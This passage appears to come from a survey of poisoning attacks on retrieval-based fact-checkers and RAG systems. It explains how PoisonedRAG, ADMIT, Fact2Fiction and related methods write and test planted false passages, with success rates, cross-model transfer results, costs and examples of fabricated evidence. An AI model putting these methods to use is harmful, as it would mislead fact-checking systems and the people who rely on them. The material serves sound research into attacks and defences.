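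A verifier-based filter should remove such sentences, but it may miss some. Thorne and Vlachos had already found that negation made verifiers much less accurate, and V_A is a similar verifier.

Separately generated sentences can also contradict one another. In one test, GPT-2 generated three sentences to support the false statement that Columbia Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, with release dates of 2004, 2009 and 2012. Four sentences about the actor Tim Roth contained four different dates of birth. The claim doesn't specify these details, so GPT-2 generates them separately each time. Filtering doesn't help, because V_A compares each sentence with the claim, not with the other planted sentences.

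KGAT does not check sentences for this kind of inconsistency, but a careful reader would notice it. He et al. later dealt with the problem by planning the false answer to every sub-question before writing any evidence, so that the planted texts would be consistent with each other.

### Planting evidence against true claims

To discredit a true claim, the attacker first needs a counterclaim for the generator to support. Du and colleagues tried to produce counterclaims automatically, using two models in addition to the text generator. A masked language model proposed replacements for the most important word in the claim, and an entailment model chose the one that seemed to contradict the original most strongly. The attack failed, as KGAT's accuracy on SUP claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%.

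Many of the counterclaims were useless. One changed "Harry Potter series" to "Harry bee series". Another replaced the claim that Bessie Smith was a singer with the claim that she was a vegetarian, which doesn't contradict it. Some FEVER claims, such as "Girl is an album", are hard to contradict without adding "not".

Du and colleagues then wrote counterclaims for 100 SUP claims by hand. Accuracy rose again, from 92% to 93%. Grover sometimes generated text that confirmed the original claim despite the false headline. Even for the headline about Bessie Smith being a vegetarian, it generated text about her singing in a choir. Du and colleagues suspect that Grover had learned facts about well-known people during training and relied on them.

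Abdelnabi and Fritz repeated the experiment with 150 hand-written counterclaims and their fine-tuned GPT-2. Some named a rival fact, such as a different birth year or film director. Others used negation, a statement of the opposite, or another fact that might also be true, such as "Jack Falahee is a singer" for the claim that he is an actor. This time accuracy fell as they planted more sentences, but they describe the attack's success as limited.

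They also tested the attack without the original evidence. KGAT's accuracy on the 150 claims was 91.3% with all the evidence and 42.0% once they removed the sentences annotated as evidence. Adding the planted sentences then raised accuracy to 52.6%, so some of the planted text must have supported the true claim. But the share of changed verdicts that were NEI fell from 86.4% to 38.4%, which implies that the share of all claims KGAT marked REF, the opposite verdict, rose from about 7% to about 24%. The generator could therefore sometimes produce refuting evidence, but most claims did not receive the opposite verdict even with the genuine evidence removed.

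### Whether verifiers look for any agreement

In several published examples, KGAT kept its SUP verdict even though planted sentences outnumbered the genuine one. For *Soul Food*, three planted sentences named Columbia Pictures as the studio, while the genuine sentence correctly named Fox 2000 Pictures. The probability KGAT assigned to SUP fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that KGAT may look for any sentence that agrees with the claim and give too little weight to those that disagree. This would explain why planting sentences works much better for making false claims look true than for making true claims look false. One planted sentence supporting a false claim would be enough, even if genuine evidence contradicts it, while sentences planted against a true claim would make little difference because it already has a sentence in its favour. They point out that FEVER's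 training data doesn't teach verifiers to handle conflicting evidence.

The experiment shows the difference in outcome for one main victim, one generator and 150 claims, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The test without the original evidence shows that much of the planted text failed to refute the claim. KGAT's attention to the original evidence can't explain the attack's failures in that test, because the evidence was missing.

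Even the published examples that look like clear refutations are debatable. In one, the claim calls Tim Roth English and four planted sentences call him American. Under FEVER's guidelines, a second nationality is not enough to refute the first, so KGAT's unchanged verdict may have been correct. One of the *Soul Food* sentences describes a later video release, which a different studio could have handled.

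Another possible explanation is the imbalance in FEVER's training data. More than half of the training claims are SUP and only about a fifth are REF, so a verifier might favour SUP whenever the evidence conflicts. A better test would use equal numbers of clear, human-written supporting and refuting sentences for the same claims, and compare verifiers trained on balanced and unbalanced data.

Later work casts doubt on whether true claims are generally safe from planting. Wu and colleagues attacked 50 SUP and 50 REF claims from each dataset and counted only complete reversals. With five planted passages per claim and GPT-4o as the verifier, they succeeded on 63% of the FEVER claims and 82% of the SciFact claims. At most 50 of the successes in each dataset could have been REF claims, so at least 13 true FEVER claims and 32 true SciFact claims must have changed to REF.

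Better counterclaims may be part of the reason. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, argue that inserting "not" often fails because the result neither displaces genuine evidence in the rankings nor reads like evidence. They prompted a language model to use five other tactics, such as citing an authority or narrowing the scope of the claim. To counter the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations towards sick pay for contractors and seasonal workers, the model wrote that the sick leave contributions covered only full-time corporate employees. They added these sentences to the evidence used to train the verifier and left the test evidence clean, so their results don't show how well the tactics would work against a verifier already in use.

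## Large language models in place of purpose-trained parts

Abdelnabi and Fritz fine-tuned their retriever, verifier and generators on FEVER's labelled claims. An attacker can now describe the same tasks to a general-purpose language model in a prompt, which removes most of the need for training and labelled data.

Three attacks work this way. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) attacks systems that answer general questions. ADMIT (Wu and colleagues) and Fact2Fiction (He and colleagues) target fact-checkers and use PoisonedRAG as their baseline. The table shows what each attack uses for each task.

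| Task | Abdelnabi and Fritz | PoisonedRAG | ADMIT | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what evidence the victim is likely to use | fine-tuned retriever | none | web search | the victim's justification |
| Getting false text retrieved | fine-tuned retriever | the question as a prefix | predicted queries as a prefix | predicted queries for each sub-question |
| Testing the text before planting it | fine-tuned verifier | prompted model | prompted model | none |
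| Writing the text | fine-tuned generator | prompted model | prompted model | prompted model |

### PoisonedRAG

If an attacker wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI, Zou and colleagues reason that a planted text must meet two conditions. The victim's retriever must rank the text among the top results for the question (the retrieval condition), and a language model must give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition). The two can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very highly but contain no answer.

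PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The planted text P is a prefix S joined to a short false passage I, written P = S ⊕ I. The attacker uses the question itself as S and has GPT-4 write I in about 30 words. The attacker then gives a language model the question with I as its only context. If the model gives the false answer, the attacker keeps I. Otherwise, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to 50 attempts. The attack needed only one to three queries per text on average.

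The trial answer replaces a surrogate verifier and requires no training. The attack doesn't need a surrogate retriever either, since even access to the victim's own retriever hardly helped. In a white-box version, Zou and colleagues used that retriever's gradients to improve the prefix, which took about 26 seconds per text. With PaLM 2 as the victim's language model, this version succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of questions in three datasets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the version that copied the question.

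Both parts of the planted text, the question and the false passage, can matter. On Natural Questions, one of the three datasets, planting the question alone filled every retrieval slot but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Planting the false passages without the question filled about half of the slots and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another of the datasets, adding the question made no difference because the false passages already ranked highly without it.

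The 3% result differs from the result for KGAT, which was most easily misled by a copy of the claim. He et al. found something similar to the 3% result with DEFAME and InFact. Planting a false claim as evidence for itself, or a bare denial as evidence against a true claim, reversed only 15% to 20% of verdicts. Language models seem to be more easily misled by text that at least looks like evidence, so the writing matters more than it did with KGAT.

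### Why fact-checking is harder to attack

The success rates of 90% and above come from a test that favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, and the victim system retrieved five, so the retrieved texts were often all planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved results include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

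Wu and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to fact-checking. When they planted one of the ten retrieved passages, the attack reversed between 19% and 37% of GPT-4o's verdicts, depending on the dataset. When they planted five of the ten, it reversed between 43% and 75%. Genuine evidence clearly reduces the attack's success, but one false passage can sometimes outweigh it.

PoisonedRAG's trial is part of the problem. The language model reads the false passage without any contrary evidence, so even a weak passage can pass. A fact-checker will usually have retrieved something that contradicts the passage.

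### How ADMIT tests its passages

ADMIT includes contrary evidence in the trial. The attacker uses a stand-in for the victim's language model, which Wu and colleagues call a "proxy verifier", and stand-ins for the victim's genuine evidence, which they call "proxy passages".

The attack first turns the claim into short search queries, runs them on the open web and cuts the results into passages of up to 50 words. It then keeps three passages that oppose the verdict the attacker wants. For example, if the attacker wants a false claim marked SUP, it keeps passages that refute the claim.

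GPT-4o then writes a false passage of up to 50 words. In a separate step, GPT-4o acts as the proxy verifier and returns a verdict on the claim after reading the false passage and the three genuine ones. If the attacker wants this verdict, the passage is ready. Otherwise, the generator receives the verdict and the opposing passages, analyzes why its passage failed, and writes another. The attack clears this history every few rounds because GPT-4o otherwise tended to change only a few words of a failed passage. After 50 rounds, the attacker uses the last version even if it has failed.

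One published example uses the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. A proxy passage said that Amsterdam was the capital and The Hague the administrative centre. The first false passage said that Amsterdam was not the capital, and the proxy verifier rejected it. Several other approaches also failed. The version that worked called Amsterdam the constitutional capital but The Hague the "de facto capital".

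Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the attack succeeds by giving more weight to something the evidence already makes plausible, rather than by inventing a new story. That fits the Dutch example, but some of their other successful attacks are inventions. One reports a newly identified waterway that gives Alabama an Atlantic coast. Another is a fabricated joint statement from two health agencies confirming that pets have infected people with COVID-19.

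Limiting the attack to one draft made it markedly less successful, but many claims don't need repeated revision. In a test on 100 FEVER claims, the first draft succeeded against the proxy verifier for 41 claims, and 65 claims had a successful passage within five rounds.

### The parts ADMIT still needs

The main description of ADMIT includes only one trained component, the small stance classifier mentioned earlier. The published algorithm uses ChatGPT to classify stance instead. If the experiments followed the algorithm, ADMIT doesn't require the attacker to train anything.

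Web search is also optional. Wu and colleagues tried replacing the search results with opposing passages that a language model generated without outside sources. The table shows success against GPT-4o when five of the ten retrieved passages were planted.

| Dataset | Proxy passages from web search | Proxy passages from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 74% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 42% |
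| SciFact | 82% | 78% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 63% |

FEVER's claims are mostly about well-known people, places and films, so a language model can probably predict the content of the genuine evidence. It is less able to do so for specialised health claims. Searching therefore helps most with specialised claims, for which an attacker would also find it hardest to judge the passages without help.

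### What lies behind the 86% average

Wu and colleagues tested 11 language models as the victim's verifier, using 100 claims from each of the four datasets in the table. They report an average ASR of 86%, counting only verdicts that flipped from SUP to REF or from REF to SUP. These results come from systems that used Contriever-ms, one of four retrievers they tested. They tested the other three only to see whether the planted passages ranked highly.

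The 86% figure matches the results for five planted passages when the system retrieves five. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more genuine evidence. The table's first two rows give the averages that Wu and colleagues report, and the third gives an average of their detailed results.

| Planted passages among those retrieved | Open models | Reasoning models | Commercial models |
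|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 of 5 | 90% | 86% | 84% |
| 5 of 10 | 80% | 67% | 65% |
| 1 of 10 | 56% | 50% | 39% |

The open group contains Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which anyone can download. The commercial group contains GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning group contains o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which work through a problem at length before answering. The open models were the most vulnerable in all three rows, although Wu and colleagues describe the reasoning models as the most vulnerable.

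ADMIT is meant for situations in which most of the retrieved evidence is credible. But in the setting that produced the 86% figure, planted passages filled 89% to 98% of the five retrieval slots, depending on the dataset, so for many claims all the evidence given to the model was false.

A single genuine passage can make a large difference. On SciFact, four planted passages out of five reversed 56% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 62% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Planting a fifth, which usually pushed out the last genuine passage, raised these figures to 95% and 94%. This effect is probably the main reason for the gap between the headline figure and the rest of the table.

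The number of genuine passages matters less than whether any of them settles the claim. Across all 11 models, one planted passage among ten succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 46% for one among five. The extra five passages ranked lower and may have been mostly irrelevant.

The attack's success also depends on the victim model's own knowledge. Wu and colleagues grouped FEVER claims by GPT-4o's verdict from memory, its verdict with retrieved evidence, and the correct label. The attack reversed 52% of verdicts when all three agreed and 75% when memory and retrieved evidence disagreed. It succeeded 98% of the time when neither could settle the claim. An attacker would have the best chance with an obscure claim that has little published evidence for or against it.

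Unlike attacks that hide evidence, ADMIT rarely leaves the system undecided. With up to five of the five passages planted on FEVER, it reversed 81% of GPT-4o's verdicts and changed another 10% to "not enough information" (NEI). By contrast, hidden-character edits to KGAT's evidence mostly produced NEI.

### A simpler attack with one passage

ADMIT had the highest success rate in 88% of the comparisons with other attacks, but its lead is less clear when the attacker can plant only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* introduced a rival attack, CorruptRAG, for this situation. The attacker plants a passage asserting that the sources giving the other answer are out of date. The examples that Wu and colleagues publish use nearly the same wording each time, with the claim filled in.

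With one planted passage among ten, GPT-4o's verdicts changed as follows:

| Dataset | ADMIT | CorruptRAG | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| HealthVer | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| SciFact | 48% | 50% | 28% |
| Climate-FEVER | 40% | 49% | 37% |

Each figure comes from 100 claims, so gaps of two or three points mean little. ADMIT clearly beat CorruptRAG only on FEVER, and the results for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini were similar. Repeated trials and revisions may add little when the attacker can inject only one passage. They did help with five passages, where ADMIT led CorruptRAG by 9 to 32 points on all four datasets for GPT-4o.

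### Whether the justification goes along with the verdict

A false verdict is more persuasive with a convincing explanation. Wu and colleagues report that every successful attack produced a justification that was consistent with the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation.

Wu and colleagues' own examples make this hard to accept. The Alabama passage was written to discredit the true claim that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. The victim model o1-mini returned REF, as the attacker wanted, but its justification was that the context indicated only Florida borders both. Anyone who read the justification would see the contradiction. Wu and colleagues also mention that models sometimes gave the false verdict while expressing doubts about the evidence. So the attack seems to control the verdict more reliably than the explanation.

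### Transfer between language models

An attacker rarely knows which language model a fact-checker uses, so it matters whether a passage tested on one model works on another. Wu and colleagues used the same model as both generator and proxy verifier, then tested the passages on four victim systems.

| Victim's model | Attacker uses Qwen2.5-14B | Attacker uses Qwen2.5-32B | Attacker uses GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
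| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 62% | 61% |

Testing on the victim's own model brought no advantage. Passages written and tested with Qwen2.5-32B worked as well on GPT-4o as passages written and tested with GPT-4o itself, because a fluent false report gives any model the same misleading information. BERT-ATTACK's word substitutions, by contrast, lost much of their effect on a second model because they exploited weaknesses particular to the first.

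The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model never did better as the attacker than the 32-billion one, and it did about ten points worse against three of the four victims. Both models are free to download, so an attacker doesn't depend on a company that might detect or block the misuse.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 200 claims from each dataset, and eight never refused to write the passages. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 6.5% of the time on FEVER and 23% on HealthVer.

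An attacker's trial can be inaccurate even when it uses the same model as the victim. As the proxy verifier, GPT-4o accepted passages for 65 of 100 FEVER claims within five rounds, and the main experiments allowed up to 50. Yet one planted passage among ten reversed only 44% of GPT-4o's verdicts on FEVER when it was the victim. The trial included three genuine passages as a proxy for the victim's evidence, but the victim had nine. Uncertainty about the evidence may therefore matter more to the attacker than uncertainty about the model. Adding more proxy passages to the trial did not solve this, and three worked best overall.

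Training can still be useful for an attacker with many targets. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 passages from earlier attacks so that it could write a new one in a single attempt. The victim models answered questions adapted from HotpotQA, and NEI counted as a successful attack, so the results aren't comparable with those above.

### How splitting the claim weakens PoisonedRAG

ADMIT and PoisonedRAG both generate evidence about the claim as a whole, but an agentic fact-checker may never search for the whole claim. For the claim about Sean Connery's letter, PoisonedRAG might plant a statement that the actor's close friends confirm he wrote it.

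Such a statement wouldn't answer the question of where the letter was first published, and the retriever may leave it out because it doesn't closely resemble that question. The system then combines its partial answers, and a finding that the letter came from a satirical website can outweigh several false answers.

He and colleagues measured the effect of splitting a claim by comparing two agentic systems that do this, DEFAME and InFact, with a plain RAG system that searches for the claim directly. With planted texts equal to 8% of the genuine ones, the PoisonedRAG attack reversed 57.4% of the plain system's verdicts, 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. Splitting the claim therefore reduced the attack's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points.

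Some systems called agents don't have this protection. Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on ReAct agents, which search, read the results and decide what to do next. Between 37% and 65% of attacks succeeded with one planted passage per claim, and between 88% and 94% succeeded with five. In the published examples, the agent searches for the subject of the claim and gives its verdict as soon as it finds a relevant statement. It doesn't work through a list of separate questions, so a passage about the whole claim can still mislead it.

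### How Fact2Fiction plans its evidence

Fact2Fiction uses two prompted roles, a planner and an executor. GPT-4o-mini fills both in the main experiments. The planner imitates a fact-checker and splits the claim into as many as ten sub-questions, then generates a false answer to each. The executor writes texts of up to 30 words that support those answers. Each text starts with a search query that the victim might use.

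There is no proxy verifier. Instead, the planner works from the justification that the real system gave when the attacker submitted the claim beforehand.

The planner uses this information first to choose the false answers. He and colleagues give the example of a false claim that a new food bill in New Zealand bans gardening. According to the system's justification, the bill slightly limits community gardening but leaves people free to grow their own food and trade it. Without the justification, the planner might answer only that the bill restricts gardening. If it has the justification, it can contradict the point on which the original verdict depended by inventing strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, which supposedly limit private gardening as well.

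The planner also uses the justification to decide how many texts each sub-question should get. It scores each one from 0 to 10 for its importance to the original verdict and divides the texts in proportion:

mₖ = m × wₖ / Σₛ wₛ

Here m is the total number of texts, wₖ is the score of sub-question k, and mₖ is its share of the texts, which the planner converts to a whole number. In an invented example, an attacker with 20 texts and three sub-questions scored 10, 6 and 4 would assign them ten, six and four texts. A question about public reaction to the food bill would get few texts because the answer hardly affects the verdict.

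### What the justification is worth

He and colleagues removed each use of the justification in turn. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the number of planted texts equals 1% of the number of genuine ones (about eight per claim) and 8% (about 66 per claim).

| Attack | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
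| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| False answers chosen without the justification | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Texts divided equally among sub-questions | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |

In the main comparison, Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG by 8.9 to 21.2 points on the two agentic systems across all amounts of planted text. With few texts, that advantage depended on how the planner divided them among the sub-questions. When it divided eight texts equally, success on InFact fell by 12.4 points, and Fact2Fiction did no better than PoisonedRAG. About 66 texts were enough to cover every sub-question, and dividing them equally lowered success by only three or four points.

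Using the justification to choose the false answers made less difference, between 1.5 and 6.6 points in these tests. He et al. didn't test an attacker who had no access to the justification. That attacker could still guess which sub-questions matter most, so the 12.4 points may overstate what a system would gain by withholding its justification.

On InFact, about a quarter of the retrieved evidence was planted under either attack, yet Fact2Fiction reversed 46.0% of verdicts and PoisonedRAG 35.8%, so better retrieval can't explain Fact2Fiction's advantage at 1%. A fairly small share of false evidence can be enough to reverse a verdict if it answers the questions that decide it.

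He and colleagues also report that Fact2Fiction needs only 6.3% to 12.5% as many texts as PoisonedRAG for a similar effect. These figures compare Fact2Fiction at 1% or 2% with PoisonedRAG at 16%, but PoisonedRAG had stopped improving much by then. On InFact, it reversed 43.1% of verdicts at 2% and only 45.3% at 8%. Fact2Fiction at 1% beat PoisonedRAG at 2%, which suggests that Fact2Fiction needs closer to half as many texts when adding texts still improves both attacks.

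These success rates cover only claims that the system judged correctly before the attack, 269 of 500 for DEFAME and 274 of 500 for InFact. The excluded claims include those the system got wrong and those whose correct verdict was neither SUP nor REF. This keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks, but 63.6% on DEFAME is then only about 171 claims, or 34% of the full set.

Some reversals may also be due to chance. He and colleagues ran the language models at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, and they don't report how many verdicts changed when they repeated the check with no planted text.

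### Results with other models

Fact2Fiction's results varied with the victim's language model. When DEFAME used Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, Fact2Fiction at 1% reversed about 25% of verdicts instead of 42.4%, and its lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to three or four points. At 8%, it reversed about 46% and led by about 17 points. The claimed lead of at least 8.9 points therefore holds for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other two models.

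Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, as the attacker's planner and executor raised success against DEFAME running GPT-4o-mini from 42.4% to 50.9% at 1%, and from 63.6% to 70.6% at 8%. The same change did not consistently help PoisonedRAG, perhaps because its prompt requires much less planning. The comparison is uncertain because He and colleagues give two different figures for PoisonedRAG at 1%, 33.5% and 25.2%, in what appears to be the same test.

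Replacing the victim's retriever had little effect. Fact2Fiction's success rate at 1% stayed at 46.0% on InFact and fell by 1.5 points on DEFAME when both systems used Qwen3-Embedding, a newer and larger retriever.

All the language models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced most of them. Success rates could be higher or lower with newer models, which may be better both at noticing false evidence and at writing it. The GPT-5 results in *The Facade of Truth*, described in the previous section, suggest that plain fabrications may lose much of their effect while revised ones keep more of it. If so, the trial and revision steps would matter more against a current system than they did in the tests on GPT-4o.

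## What the attacker's models cost to build and run

Some attacks on evidence require two or three trained models, while others need only written instructions for an existing language model. In the table, "prompted" means that the attacker uses a general-purpose language model for that task. The last column gives the number of queries made while preparing the attack.

| Attack | Retriever | Verifier | Generator | Labelled data | Queries to the victim |
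|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variation | R_A | V_A | off-the-shelf word embeddings and language model | for R_A and V_A | none |
| Contextualized replace | R_A | V_A | off-the-shelf BERT | for R_A and V_A | none |
| Hidden characters, verifier-guided | R_A | V_A | none | for R_A and V_A | none |
| Look-alike characters, retriever-guided | R_A | none | none | for R_A | none |
| Omitting paraphrase | R_A | none | off-the-shelf PEGASUS | for R_A | none |
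| Omitting generate | R_A | none | fine-tuned GPT-2 | for R_A and the generator | none |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | R_A | V_A (none in the retriever-only version) | fine-tuned T5 | for every model used | none |
| Supporting generation | none | V_A, for filtering only | fine-tuned GPT-2 | for the generator, and V_A if used | none |
| AdvAdd | none | none | off-the-shelf Grover | none | none |
| PoisonedRAG | none | prompted | prompted | none | none |
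| ADMIT | web search | prompted | prompted | none, or some for a stance classifier | none |
| Fact2Fiction | none | none | prompted | none | at least one per claim |

Abdelnabi and Fritz designed or adapted the first eight attacks. They used a retriever to choose V_A's training sentences for NEI claims, so filtered supporting generation needs a retriever during preparation, though not during the attack. The table omits this dependency.

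*Debate to Deceive* (2026) relies on the victim more heavily than Fact2Fiction does. Two language-model agents debate how to word a false passage, insert it directly into the victim's evidence and revise it in response to the verdict. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate verifier but must query the victim repeatedly. The attack would also be slow against a fact-checker that gathers its own evidence, because the attacker would have to publish each draft and wait for the system to find it.

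An attacker pays for labelled data and training once, but pays for generating and scoring text again with every new claim.

### Labelled data

Most of the attacks that Abdelnabi and Fritz tested worked nearly as well when they trained the attack models on a random tenth of FEVER's training set, or about 14,500 claims (roughly 8,000 SUP, 3,000 REF and 3,500 NEI). The GPT-2 and T5 generators train only on SUP claims, so an attacker could build one from about 8,000 claims.

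FEVER is free to download, so the attacker pays nothing for these labels. Creating them from scratch would be expensive. If writing and labelling a claim took three minutes (an assumed figure), 14,500 claims would take 725 hours, and the full training set would take more than 7,000.

Supporting generation was more effective with less training data. Trained on 10% of the claims, it reduced KGAT's accuracy to 25.1%, compared with 28.9% for AdvAdd. These figures appear to be averages over REF and NEI claims, because AdvAdd's separate results of 42.4% and 15.5% average to 28.95%. Averaged the same way, KGAT's accuracy against supporting generation trained on the full set is 37.1%, about 12 points higher than with the smaller set.

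The simpler sentences that GPT-2 wrote with less data probably explain much of the improvement, but the amount of training may also have contributed. The published settings are 20 passes through the data in batches of four, or about 400,000 updates for 80,000 SUP claims. If Abdelnabi and Fritz kept those settings for the smaller set, that generator received only 40,000 updates. If the shorter training caused the improvement, an attacker might get it with the full dataset by stopping early.

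All of these subsets came from the victim's training data, so the attacker's claims had the same annotators, style and source (Wikipedia) as the victim's. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed with a small sample of the victim's training data. It doesn't show how well an attacker would do with 14,500 claims of their own, or whether a surrogate trained on FEVER would help against a system trained on political claims from news sites. Abdelnabi and Fritz mention private and differently distributed training data as possible extensions of their scheme, but did not test them.

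### Training time

Training the models costs little compared with creating labels. V_A needs four passes through the data, T5 needs 12 and GPT-2 needs 20. Assuming ten updates per second on one graphics processor rented at $2 an hour, GPT-2's 400,000 updates would take about 11 hours and T5's 240,000 just under seven, for a total of about $36. With a tenth of the data, both runs together would take less than two hours.

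These rough estimates assume one evidence sentence per claim, although some claims have more, and they exclude failed runs and engineers' time. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of 725 hours of annotation.

### When the surrogate differs from the victim

A surrogate is most useful if the attacker can build it once and use it against many systems. The table gives KGAT's accuracy on SUP claims when Abdelnabi and Fritz replaced the victim's own BERT ranker with another retriever. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.0%.

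| Attacker's retriever | Hidden characters | Contextualized replace |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | 39.6% | 50.7% |
| BERT with a different random start | 40.6% | 50.8% |
| ESIM | 43.1% | 53.1% |

White-box access to the retriever gave the attacker an advantage of at most one point over using a separately trained BERT model, and two to four points over using ESIM. On REF claims, the choice of retriever changed accuracy by about one point or less.

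However, this is a fairly easy test for a surrogate retriever, because in both attacks R_A only chooses which sentences to edit, and FEVER claims have so little evidence that even a mediocre retriever can find it. The comparison leaves out the retriever-guided character attack, which a mismatch might weaken more because it depends on R_A's exact scores.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also ran the attacks unchanged on three victims with different verifiers. The table gives accuracy on SUP claims. The hidden-character attacks used V_A and made at most five changes per sentence.

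| Attack | KGAT with BERT | CorefBERT | KGAT with RoBERTa | CorefRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Lexical variation | 68.9% | 67.7% | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Contextualized replace | 50.7% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Look-alike characters | 39.6% | 39.9% | 60.6% | 65.1% |
| Deletion codes | 38.9% | 39.2% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| Reordering codes | 37.8% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 49.9% |
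| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0% | 50.7% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Omitting generate | 29.9% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

The attacks worked about equally well on CorefBERT and the original victim, both of which use BERT. On the two RoBERTa systems, attacks that change visible words left accuracy two to six points higher than on the original victim, though part of that gap exists without any attack. Look-alike characters and deletion codes lost much more of their effect on these systems, leaving accuracy 21 to 27 points higher.

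Reordering codes lost only 10 to 12 points. They change the stored order of the characters, which may confuse a model even if its vocabulary can represent every character. With 12 changes, reordering codes reduced the two RoBERTa systems' accuracy to 36.8% and 34.9%, slightly below the original victim's accuracy with five changes. An attacker could therefore make up for the wrong surrogate by making more edits, without extra training, but the additional control codes would make the attack easier for software to detect.

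All four victim models use KGAT's method of combining evidence and were trained on FEVER. The results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a new surrogate for each variant of a system, but they provide little evidence about victims with a different design. The language-model attacks covered in the previous section transferred across a wider range of models.

### When someone rewords the claim

A claim often changes as people repeat it. If each new wording required a new attack, the cost per claim would multiply.

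Most of the damage to KGAT remained when Abdelnabi and Fritz reworded the claims, but the new wordings stayed close to the originals. "Tilda Swinton is a vegan," for example, became "There is a person named Tilda Swinton who is a vegan." They generated the new versions with PEGASUS, required each to keep every name in the original, and chose the one their retriever scored as closest to it. About 70% of the data remained after all the exclusions. The name requirement would have ruled out a version that called Tilda Swinton "the star of *Orlando*," so the test covers ordinary repetition of a claim better than a determined effort to rephrase it.

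He and colleagues ran a similar test on language-model systems, with planted texts equal to 1% of the genuine ones. When the victim checked a paraphrased claim, Fact2Fiction's success rate fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's hardly changed, from 33.5% to 34.2% on DEFAME and from 35.8% to 35.4% on InFact. Fact2Fiction may be more sensitive because it prepares answers to particular sub-questions, and a new wording can lead the victim to generate different ones. Fact2Fiction still did better than PoisonedRAG on both systems.

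In these tests, one set of texts usually worked for several wordings of a claim, but a different claim about the same subject would generally need its own set.

### Computation for each claim

The table shows how many texts Abdelnabi and Fritz's models had to generate and score, calculated from their published settings. For attacks that edit existing sentences, the count is the number of sentences multiplied by the number of candidates for each.

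| Attack | Texts generated per claim | Scores needed to choose among them |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting paraphrase | 5 × 20 = 100 | 100 from R_A |
| Omitting generate | 5 × 20 = 100 | 100 from R_A |
| Claim-aligned rewriting, filtered | 2 × 60 = 120 | 120 from V_A or R_A |
| Supporting generation, filtered | 160 | 160 from V_A |

Rewriting also needs scores to decide which words to mask. Ranking the words of two 25-word sentences takes another 52 scores, for a total of 172. All attacks that edit existing text need further R_A scores to find the right sentences.

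Filtering accounts for most of this work. Without it, rewriting generates two sentences per claim instead of 120. But the models are small by current standards, so the extra generation takes little computing time. Supporting generation produces 80 times as many sentences as the attacker will use. If one processor could generate and score 100 sentences a second (an assumed speed), this would take 1.6 seconds per claim, or under half an hour for 1,000 claims.

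Hidden-character attacks take more computation because each round of the evolutionary search scores a pool of edited sentences. If the pool contains 100 candidates (an invented figure), a three-round search needs 400 scores per sentence, including 100 for the starting pool. The original method's ten rounds would need 1,100.

With that pool size, the full experiment on more than 90,000 claim-sentence pairs would require 36 million scores for three rounds or 99 million for ten. At 100 scores a second, one processor would take about four days for three rounds or eleven days for ten. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran separate searches for look-alike characters, reordering codes and deletion codes, so stopping at three rounds instead of ten would have saved several weeks in total.

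An attacker targeting one claim could run ten rounds on five sentences in less than a minute at the same speed, because this would require only 5,500 scores. The three-round limit reflects the time needed to test an attack on thousands of claims.

### The price of prompted models

Attackers who use commercial language models usually pay by the token. Wu and colleagues report the cost of running ADMIT with GPT-4o as both writer and verifier, and their figures imply prices of about $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. All the estimates below use those rates, though prices for newer models may differ.

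Each round of ADMIT takes at least two calls. A passage that passed its test in the first round cost just under one cent on average, and one that needed five rounds cost 2.6 cents. Wu and colleagues report an overall average of 1.3 cents per successful passage.

That average leaves out the 35 of 100 FEVER claims that had no successful passage after five rounds. If each of those also cost 2.6 cents, the total would rise from $0.85 to about $1.77, or 2.7 cents per success.

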